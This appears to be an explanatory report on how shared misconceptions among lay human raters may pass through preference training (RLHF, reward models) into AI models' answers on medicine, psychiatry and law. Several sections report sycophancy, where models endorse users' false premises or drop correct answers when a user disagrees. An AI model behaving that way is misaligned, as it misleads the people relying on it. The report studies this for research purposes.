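# How the lay beliefs of human raters shape what AI models say about medicine, psychiatry and law

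## How raters' judgements train a model, and who the raters are

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of documents, much of it from the web. The model can then write fluently, one fragment at a time, but it does not reliably answer questions well, because the web contains bad answers and many unanswered questions as well as good answers. To turn the model into an assistant, developers show people two or more answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the sort of answer people pick.

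Many of these raters know no more about the subject than the user who asked. Random mistakes would do little damage, because they mostly cancel out over thousands of judgements. But large numbers of people believe that antibiotics cure colds, that people with schizophrenia are generally dangerous, or that couples in England who live together long enough acquire a "common-law marriage". When many raters make a mistake in the same direction (a shared error), collecting more judgements does not average it out. This report examines whether shared errors pass from raters into models, and what developers can do about them.

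In this report, a lay rater is a person paid to judge model answers in a field where they have no professional training. A specialist rater has a professional qualification in the field. The same person can be either, depending on the subject, so a barrister who is a specialist rater for answers about cohabitation law would be a lay rater for answers about colds. A misconception is a common public belief that the relevant profession rejects on good evidence.

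### From a pair of answers to a trained model

OpenAI gave an unusually full account of the process for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to copy them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, not yet trained on anyone's preferences, is the base policy, a set of probabilities over all the answers it might give.

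Raters then compared answers. Suppose a user has had a cold for four days and asks whether antibiotics would help. The model produces several answers. One explains that a virus causes the cold and that antibiotics will not help. Another suggests asking the doctor for a short course. The rater ranks one above the other, and that ranking is the label. Records of this kind are called preference data. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave up to 36 pairs.

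A ranking does not record why the rater preferred an answer, so a preference for its warm tone looks the same as a preference for its medical content. The ranking may not record doubt either. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let its raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the rest equally (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so there was usually no second label to show disagreement.

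Next, the developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training raises the scores of answers that raters preferred and lowers the scores of those they did not choose, until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. This step does not check answers against a textbook. If raters reliably favour the answer recommending a short course of antibiotics, a reward model that predicts their choices well gives that answer the higher score.

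A reward model apparently learns mostly what raters have in common, and little that is peculiar to individuals. OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they had trained on. This is reassuring about the influence of eccentric raters, but less so about errors that raters share.

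In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. InstructGPT went through this cycle 256,000 times on about 31,000 prompts, and no human labelled any of those answers. Training a model on raters' choices is called preference training. Some later methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data, but they still rely on the raters' choices. Because the reward model generalises from its examples, a rater who misjudges one question about colds can influence answers to questions that no rater saw.

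Anthropic's early procedure differed mainly in that crowdworkers judged replies during a conversation. A crowdworker chatted with the model about any topic, saw two possible replies at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. For part of the project, the researchers retrained the models roughly every week on the newest choices.

### Three popular beliefs

The three examples differ in ways that matter later, so it is worth being exact about each.

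Colds are caused by viruses, and antibiotics act on bacteria, so doctors hold that antibiotics do not cure a cold and that taking them needlessly exposes the patient to side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. The 2022 Eurobarometer survey found that only about half of people in the European Union knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. The rest do not necessarily believe that antibiotics cure colds, since a person who doesn't know what a virus is can still know from experience that the doctor won't prescribe them for a cold. The confusion still has practical effects. *European Antibiotic Awareness Day (EAAD) 2026* (2026), from the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, focuses on infants and preschool children, who are among the people most often exposed to antibiotics although many common childhood infections do not require them.

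The law of England and Wales has no status of common-law marriage, however long a couple has lived together. A partner who leaves does not have a spouse's general claim to maintenance or to a share of the other's property, and a surviving partner does not inherit automatically if there is no will. Yet in the 2018 British Social Attitudes survey, 46% of people in England and Wales thought that cohabiting couples formed a common-law marriage. Colorado does recognise common-law marriage, so a rater there who approves an answer saying that it exists would be applying the correct law for Colorado, but the answer would be wrong for a user in Leeds.

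The belief about schizophrenia is the hardest of the three to define. Most people with the diagnosis are not violent, but psychiatrists accept that the risk of violence is somewhat higher than in the general population, particularly where alcohol or drugs are involved, so the misconception lies in the word "generally". *Stigmatising Attitudes Towards People With Depression, Bipolar Disorder, Borderline Personality, ADHD* (Morgan, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey from November 2024. In it, 6,032 Australian adults read a short description of a person called Sam, with no diagnosis named, and were asked whether people with a problem like Sam's were dangerous, unpredictable and so on. In a 2011 survey, 36.8% had called people with chronic schizophrenia dangerous. That share had fallen by 2024, when many respondents chose the neutral option. But 61.9% still called people like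 Sam unpredictable when the description was of long-term, untreated schizophrenia, and 52.8% did so when it was of the early stage of the illness.

In the United States, opinion has moved the other way. Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*, used similar descriptions and asked how likely the person was to be violent towards others. For schizophrenia, the share answering "very" or "somewhat" likely rose by roughly 13 to 16 percentage points over the 22 years. The two surveys asked different questions, and calling someone dangerous is a stronger claim than calling violence somewhat likely, so no single percentage can describe how common this belief is. Still, a sizeable minority holds it, and it is not simply fading away.

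### False beliefs and attitudes

Morgan and colleagues also measured attitudes, which, unlike beliefs, can't be marked true or false. For example, 64.4% of those who had read the description of long-term schizophrenia were unwilling to have Sam marry into the family. A model has an attitude if it has a stable tendency to evaluate or advise in one direction, such as treating psychiatric patients as dangerous, whether or not that tendency is based on a false statement. A chatbot could state the facts about violence and schizophrenia correctly when asked, and still advise a landlord to be wary of a tenant with the diagnosis.

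Public attitudes towards people with mental illness have not improved much as beliefs about it have become more accurate. Pescosolido and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2006 Americans became more likely to accept biological causes of mental illness and to recognise schizophrenia as an illness, but no more willing to live near, work with or befriend those affected. For schizophrenia, two of the measures of rejection got worse. *Dignity in mental health care* describes a similar pattern in surveys from western Germany, where between 1990 and 2020 people became more afraid of those with schizophrenia and more inclined to keep their distance in six of seven situations. If people can learn the facts about an illness and still reject those who have it, a factual quiz is a poor test of whether a model has taken on that attitude. This report includes schizophrenia mainly because it involves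 both beliefs and attitudes, whereas the antibiotics and marriage examples are almost entirely about beliefs.

### How a misconception can reach an answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that she is probably her boyfriend's common-law wife. Where did that come from? There are three candidates.

It may come from the text on which the developer first trained the model. People have repeated the myth in print for decades, and a model that predicts text learns what people write. A model can learn attitudes in the same way. *Investigating changes in mental illness stigma and discrimination*, a study of English public opinion, cites research suggesting that British newspapers have improved their coverage of schizophrenia less than their coverage of other disorders. Newspapers are the kind of text used in training.

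A misconception may come from the raters, in the way described above. InstructGPT probably picked up a habit this way, though not a misconception. OpenAI's researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. The finished model then hedged too much, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question that had one. The researchers suspected that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. "The raters" is also shorthand, because Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training the model towards their own preferences too, as they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room.

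A mistaken belief may also come from the user's own message. If a user asks, "now that we're common-law married, what happens to the house?", the model may accept that she is married even if she isn't. Researchers call this tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when it is false, sycophancy. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises, which its developers attributed to a shortage of training prompts containing them.

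These routes interact. Raters can correct or reinforce an error that came from the web, and if they like being agreed with, they can teach a model to defer to its users. So a wrong answer on its own is weak evidence that the raters caused the error. To attribute it to them, one would want to see the error grow between the base policy and the finished model, on questions where the user gives no hint of her beliefs.

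### The early rater pools

The best public descriptions of raters are several years old. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, political and the like) and which answers were better, and to write good replies to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. Knowledge of medicine or law was not among the criteria. Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

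Two years earlier, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its labellers directly, and that group leaned White and American. Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where it accepted only US workers with the site's "Masters" qualification. It chose a preferred group from the most prolific workers, based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. The researchers guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and did not filter anyone by the quality of their labels.

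| Highest education | InstructGPT labellers (19 replies) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School or some college | 10.5% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| First degree | 52.6% | 53.9% | 57.1% |
| Higher or professional degree | 36.8% (all master's) | 10.4% | 14.3% |

These raters were educated. None of the InstructGPT respondents had a doctorate, but the education categories don't show what subject people studied, so some could have been nurses or law graduates. Most were presumably laypeople on any given medical or legal question. A general education may not help much with the beliefs at issue. In Australia, Morgan and colleagues found that graduates were no less likely than others to see people like Sam as dangerous, unpredictable and incapable, and were slightly keener to keep their distance.

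OpenAI told the labellers who judged its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, which measured the model after training, it told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first and to take special care with medical and legal advice. OpenAI also generally told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This rule is sensible for subjects that people know they don't understand, such as tax treaties, but it does much less to guard against misconceptions, because someone who is sure that antibiotics cure colds sees no reason to skip a question about them.

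Anthropic gave workers stricter written guidance. It asked them to check specific claims, warned them that the model often lied, and told them in bold type not to reward it for saying something false. The assistant was supposed to be humbler on important or sensitive questions and to suggest expert advice. Still, Bai and colleagues "did not expect" much checking, and they found that workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, which are easy to spot. They did not consider this a disaster, because they never meant raters to be the main guarantee of truth. They thought other methods would probably do more for honesty, and wanted human feedback mostly for things people judge well by intuition.

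Rating practices varied. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions with citations, contractors worked from a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with the cited sources in front of them. A lay rater with a source to read can judge an answer much better than one relying on memory.

Raters in these projects also disagreed a lot. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, where choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Part of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time when comparing summaries. Low agreement suggests a lot of random error, which averages out. But the agreement rate is little help in detecting shared errors, because two raters with the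 same false belief about common-law marriage would agree with each other.

Medical and legal questions were probably a small part of the raters' work. Open questions of any kind made up 12.4% of the customer prompts used to collect InstructGPT's preference data, while nearly half asked for a piece of writing.

### The market for professionals

By 2026 laboratories were also paying experts to train models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Firms such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers and place them with AI laboratories, and Handshake AI does something similar with students, graduates and professionals. Experts now make up 30% of participants on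 Prolific, a British platform that grew by supplying volunteers for academic studies.

According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is a little over $130 each, or about twenty minutes' pay at the top lawyers' rate of $400 an hour. Most of these contractors must either work only briefly on a given day or earn far less than the headline rates, and probably both are true, so lawyers paid $400 an hour are not typical. A laboratory paying that much also has good reason to keep its lawyers for work that only a lawyer can do, such as writing model answers or rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer), and to leave everyday comparisons to lower-paid raters.

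It is hard to find out whether laboratories divide the work that way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training, repeats the details of the 40 InstructGPT contractors but found no further information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared its annotators for GPT-4 and later work. A vendor's headcount doesn't show how many of the judgements behind a current model came from specialists, whether a doctor or a layperson compared the answers about colds, or whose judgement counted when the two disagreed.

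## Four views of what lay raters do to a model

Little has been published about today's raters, so people who argue about them mostly rely on a general view of what raters do. Four such views are common, though few people hold any of them in a pure form, and some of the researchers below give arguments for more than one.

### Raters reward what they believe

In November 2024, someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that people overestimate what asking an AI means and should think of it as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet. If he is right, a chatbot's view of schizophrenia is roughly that of a layperson paid to label data, and surveys of public opinion give reason to doubt that such a view is accurate.

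Suppose a landlord asks a model whether to let a room to a man who has mentioned that he has schizophrenia. One answer says that most people with the diagnosis are not violent and suggests treating him like any other applicant. Another, equally polite, suggests asking for extra references and speaking privately to the other tenants. To a rater who believes that people with schizophrenia are generally dangerous, the second answer looks responsible and the first naive. She may never notice that her belief affects her choice, because nobody asks her whether schizophrenia makes people violent, only which answer is better. If many other raters share her belief, they will tend to choose the same answer, and the model will learn to be wary.

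Researchers usually call preference training with a reward model "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues survey its flaws in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They list "common misconceptions" among the things that can spoil labels, and add that raters' mistakes can be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which annotators' identity, beliefs and culture shaped the data they labelled.

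Some psychiatrists have a similar worry. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) borrows the clinical term "collusion", which means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it. Tahseen thinks developers do something similar when they train a model to agree with judgements of unknown reliability that they cannot check against anything else. On this account, the problem is greatest in preference data and live conversations, and least in the text used for the first stage of training. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) goes further and says that technology companies excluded mental health professionals from training their bots, though this is hard to reconcile with the market for professionals in 2026.

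So far this is mostly a plausible mechanism. Casper and colleagues give misconceptions half a sentence and list them among the problems that developers could fix within RLHF. Tahseen concedes that nobody has shown that clinicians' labels would make models safer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides some direct evidence. It used 266 misconceptions and found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. But raters who make that choice may be rewarding good prose or agreeableness, rather than an answer that matches their own beliefs.

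### The model already knows more than its raters

One view is that an afternoon of rating answers is unlikely to make a large model more ignorant of the law, because the model has already taken in more law than any rater will ever read. Zhou and colleagues put the general idea in 2023 as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the first stage of training, on text (pretraining), and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

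The common-law marriage example fits this view well. Before any rater sees an answer, the model has probably been trained on government guidance and solicitors' websites explaining that the status doesn't exist in England, along with text by many people who assume it does. A rater in Manila with no opinion on English cohabitation law cannot remove that knowledge. At most, her preference for careful, well-organised answers teaches the model to write more like a solicitor's website and less like a forum post, which would make the correct answer more likely.

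On this view, the errors come from the training text and from users. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and its creators expected models trained to predict human writing to do badly on it. As for users, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. It also cites research that traced such behaviour to late stages of the model's processing, where agreement with the user overrides facts the model has learned. Such a model might state marriage law correctly when asked a neutral question but agree with a user who has it wrong.

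Raters could still be the reason models go along with users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on three public collections of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claims, and the researchers checked whether raters had chosen the more agreeable answer. In the data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Raters often favoured agreement where the user was right. Personalisation had a clearer effect. Putting a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement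 by nearly seven percentage points on average across 14 models. This increase and the gaps in the preference data measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether personalisation or raters' preferences matter more.

The Meta results still give some reason to blame the raters. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The paper's main breakdown has no row for plainly false factual claims, such as a belief in common-law marriage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference training can strengthen such a tendency.

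The claim that later training leaves knowledge alone has problems too. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" precisely, so supporters and critics ended up arguing about different things. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) compared models before and after the whole procedure and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA's questions fell by an average of 25%. But most of the fall came from the step in which a model learns to copy example answers, before raters' comparisons are used. This is evidence that later training can make a model less truthful, but only weak evidence that raters' preferences do so.

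OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) comes closest to the situation of lay raters training a model. The researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. They hoped the strong model would draw on its existing knowledge and outperform its supervisor. But when the gap in ability was large, the strong model appeared to learn the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. The researchers were particularly concerned about systematic errors that are easy to learn, and popular misconceptions fit that description. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds that post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, can change how a model uses information it still represents internally, and so affect the quality of its judgements. A model may therefore represent English marriage law internally and still answer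 questions about it badly.

### Lay raters mostly judge how an answer sounds

On the third view, raters shape a model mostly through the kind of answer they prefer, and their beliefs about medicine or law matter little. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters reward fluent, complete and confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so training produces a system that answers courteously whether or not it has grounds for what it says.

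Two answers to a parent whose toddler has a cold might both say, correctly, that antibiotics won't help, while one also confidently gives a dose of paracetamol that is much too high. A survey of public misconceptions wouldn't find this error, because the public has no opinion about the dose. A rater who knows that antibiotics don't work on viruses would still approve the answer. People who hold this view therefore think a list of popular myths is the wrong thing to check. Myths may even be among the easier errors to catch, since somebody has usually published a correction.

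The classic evidence comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to score the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or with great authority. They then compared crowdworkers' error counts with "expert" counts, which came from the researchers' own careful checks of a subset of the texts. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The cautious texts actually contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and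 made fewer claims. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), but the researchers could not tell whether the impression of confidence raised the impression of quality or the reverse. None of this involved medical or legal advice.

Later studies mostly support this picture and make it more precise. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), raters dislike expressions of doubt but don't especially like expressions of certainty. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured a wrong answer stated directly over one with a note of doubt. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models trained to stand in for human judges also preferred the answer with the more structured layout 89.5% of the time.

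Still, raters don't always prefer confidence. InstructGPT's labellers apparently taught it to hedge too much. Raters also pay attention to content. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), they chose a correct answer 74% of the time on tasks with a definite right answer, though both answers were correct for 67% of the prompts, so they often had to choose by style. The evidence that surface features sway raters is strong, but it's less clear that raters attend to little else. A rater with a firm opinion about antibiotics may well notice when an answer contradicts it.

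### Specialists are no clean standard, and some questions are not theirs alone

Two papers cast doubt on the assumption, shared by everyone cited so far, that a right answer exists and that a specialist could supply it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists disagreed on principle about the same chatbot answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that the "ground truth" developers measure raters against results from choices about whom to ask, and that living with a condition is a kind of expertise.

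*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) applied a similar idea. It deliberately used lay annotators to judge when a health question calls for empathy, because clinicians often miss such moments and patients often disagree with clinicians about how empathetic the clinicians are. Two annotators recruited through a university department are a poor substitute for patients, but the reasoning is sound, since medical training doesn't qualify someone to decide how an answer feels to the person receiving it.

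This complaint differs from the complaint that specialists make mistakes. It implies that on some questions a lay rater is not an inferior substitute for a doctor or lawyer. Identifying those questions requires an account of what a rater's judgement is for.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the designers can overrule a rater who disagrees with them. In evidence, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, either about the world or about what a community thinks. In authority, raters give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, not because they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, and holds that they have authority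 only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to be guided by them.

| What raters supply | Whom to recruit | What disagreement among raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Usually noise, which a majority vote can settle |
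| Evidence about a community's opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Part of what the designers want to measure |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, and by this account they mostly supplied extension. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Neither group met the conditions for authority. Coyne also thinks most instructions leave raters unsure whose standard to apply, and that this may partly explain why they agree so little.

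A rater's choice may not reflect any real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the reason for consulting lay people is that they are entitled to a say, the rating procedure has to let them form an opinion first.

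### Sorting the questions

Whether antibiotics kill viruses is a question of fact, so the developer needs evidence and should get it from people who know. A perfectly representative sample of Europeans wouldn't help, because about half of them don't know the answer. A majority vote among raters is good evidence only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are largely independent. When a misconception is popular, both conditions can fail.

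Whether a patient with schizophrenia should accept weight gain and drowsiness in exchange for quieter voices is a different sort of question. A psychiatrist can say how likely each outcome is, but psychiatric knowledge can't settle how much drowsiness is worth putting up with. This seems to be a question of authority, and the patient has the best claim to it. A representative panel of strangers should not choose for him. The panel might properly decide how the model should behave when someone asks, for instance whether it should recommend an option or explain the trade-off and leave the choice to the patient. Even then, people who have taken the drugs seem to deserve more say than people who have not.

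In a third kind of case, found in law, lay opinion is part of what makes an answer correct. If a customer slips on a spill in a supermarket, a court asks whether the shop took reasonable care, and no statute sets a time limit for cleaning it up. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, explain that many such standards are meant to reflect, at least in part, how ordinary people behave and what they think. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, argues from surveys that people place the reasonable somewhere between what is usual and what would be ideal. In Coyne's terms, raters here supply evidence about a community's standards. They can still be wrong about legal rules, as when they believe that English law recognises common-law marriage, but their views on how long a shop may leave a spill are part of what a lawyer would use to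 work out the answer.

Lay opinion does not settle every legal question about what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues note that American competition law bans "unreasonable" restraints of trade, but public opinion is not meant to decide which restraints those are. It takes a lawyer to tell which sense of "reasonable" a question involves.

Which lay people the developer asks also matters. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, to 500 people and 26 models. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less and tended to favour governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. A skewed sample can make a model's answer about reasonableness wrong because what is reasonable, unlike a fact about viruses, depends partly on what people think.

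### A case that won't sort neatly

A woman in England writes that her brother, who has schizophrenia, has stopped taking his medication and says the neighbours are poisoning him. Should she try to have him taken to hospital against his will?

Some of this is factual, such as how likely he is to get worse or harm himself, whether treatment would help if he didn't want it, and what the Mental Health Act allows. A developer needs psychiatrists and lawyers for these questions, though their evidence may be weak. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The brother's own account matters too, but Tahseen points out that a patient facing detention may play down his symptoms to keep his freedom, and that clinicians have to test what he tells them.

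Neither the facts nor medical training can settle how much risk justifies detaining a man who has committed no crime. In a democracy the public has a strong claim to decide that, so it seems right to treat lay raters as authorities on it. But a rater who thinks people with schizophrenia are generally dangerous will accept detention sooner than one who doesn't, even if both care equally about liberty. Her verdict comes from a factual mistake, but it looks like a value judgement, and designers who have accepted her authority should defer to those. By respecting lay people's right to decide, designers could let in the misconception that everyone was trying to keep out. A panel on this question would at least have to hear the facts first, as a jury does.

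Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions, with different raters and procedures for each. An obvious objection is that most answers contain both fact and value, often in the same sentence. "He is ill enough to need hospital" is both a prediction and a judgement about what would justify force. Raters also find it hard to judge criteria separately. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study also tended to form an overall impression of risk instead of judging each factor separately.

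This reply shows that sorting is difficult, but sorting could still be useful. Hosking and colleagues asked the same people to judge many criteria at once. A developer could instead have a psychiatrist check and correct the predictions, then show them to a lay panel and ask whether the advice is acceptable. Somebody would still have to decide how much each verdict counts when they conflict. Coyne admits that this is unresolved, but adds that any system that reduces an answer to one score already depends on such a decision, which usually goes unstated.

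### Where the views make different predictions

Evidence can't settle who ought to have a say, but it can help with most of the rest.

- How does a misconception shared by raters become a reward? If a little under half of raters believe in common-law marriage, the better-informed majority might outvote them, or some of the error might get through anyway. The view that raters pass on their beliefs depends on its getting through.
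- Do lay raters actually prefer wrong answers, and are they worse with popular myths than with obscure errors such as a mistaken dose? If they mostly judge how an answer sounds, a myth should have no special advantage.
- Do differences between groups of raters survive training? If the model's own knowledge dominates, training on doctors' choices and training on lay people's choices should produce much the same medical facts.
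- Do finished models hold popular misconceptions, and more often than the base policy did? Anyone who blames the raters should expect so. Anyone who blames the text and the users should expect myths to stay level or fade, and to return when a user takes them for granted.
- How far do specialists agree with one another, and do they choose safer answers than lay people do? The case for replacing lay raters is much weaker if they don't.
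- Do answers improve when developers give specialists more weight, or have them write the rubrics? If the model already knows the facts, a rubric may only need to bring them out. If raters have taught it something false, the rubric has to undo that.

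## How a misconception shared by raters becomes a reward

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks a chatbot whether she has any claim on her boyfriend's house after living with him for eight years. One answer says that she is his common-law wife and entitled to a share. The other says that English law has no such status and explains the narrower claims she might have. Suppose also that 70 out of 100 lay raters prefer the first answer, though the arithmetic works the same way for any split.

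### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Running the formula backwards turns a vote into a difference in scores. If 70% of raters prefer the answer with the myth, its lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

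With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, training finds scores that match the real split among raters, so the wrong answer ends up 0.85 above the right one. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues prove a general version of this in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023). If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward model recovers their distribution of preferences over all possible answers.

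The 0.85 lead also reflects tone, length and layout. If the correct answer had been much better written, the raters might have split 50–50, which would have made the lead zero, even if just as many of them believed in common-law marriage.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared error

If 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer, a sample of 100 labels could easily show 65% or 75% by chance, because the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls below half a point. But the labels still measure how many raters prefer the wrong answer, so collecting more of them only makes the developer more certain of the wrong score.

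Unlike a shared misconception, random mistakes can shrink the correct answer's lead without reversing it. If every rater knows the law but one in five clicks the wrong button, 80% choose the correct answer, which leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted a quarter of the labels in a public dataset, and the reward model trained on them remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. When all the labels were random, the model learned essentially nothing.

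In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are competent and make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that independence is hard to get because voters who have never met can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Competence can also vary by topic, so a pool of raters could do very well on a general test of accuracy and still usually be wrong about cohabitation law.

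*Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact limit on majority voting. If a shared influence sometimes pushes all voters below 50% accuracy, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many voters there are. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), most respondents said that the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia rather than Harrisburg, probably because Philadelphia is the state's large, famous city. Giving confident people more weight did not help, because those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right. A majority vote can even be less accurate than an individual's judgement. When art professionals judged a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it in the right price range, but the majority recognised it as expensive only 10% of the time.

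Some training methods try to correct for bad labels, but they can strengthen an error that raters share. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The developer assumes that a known share of labels, usually 5% to 20%, were reversed by accident, and the formula undoes their effect. Suppose a developer assumes 10% were reversed and applies the correction to the vote on the Leeds question. Because the formula treats some of the informed minority's votes as accidents, the share preferring the myth rises from 70% to (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%.

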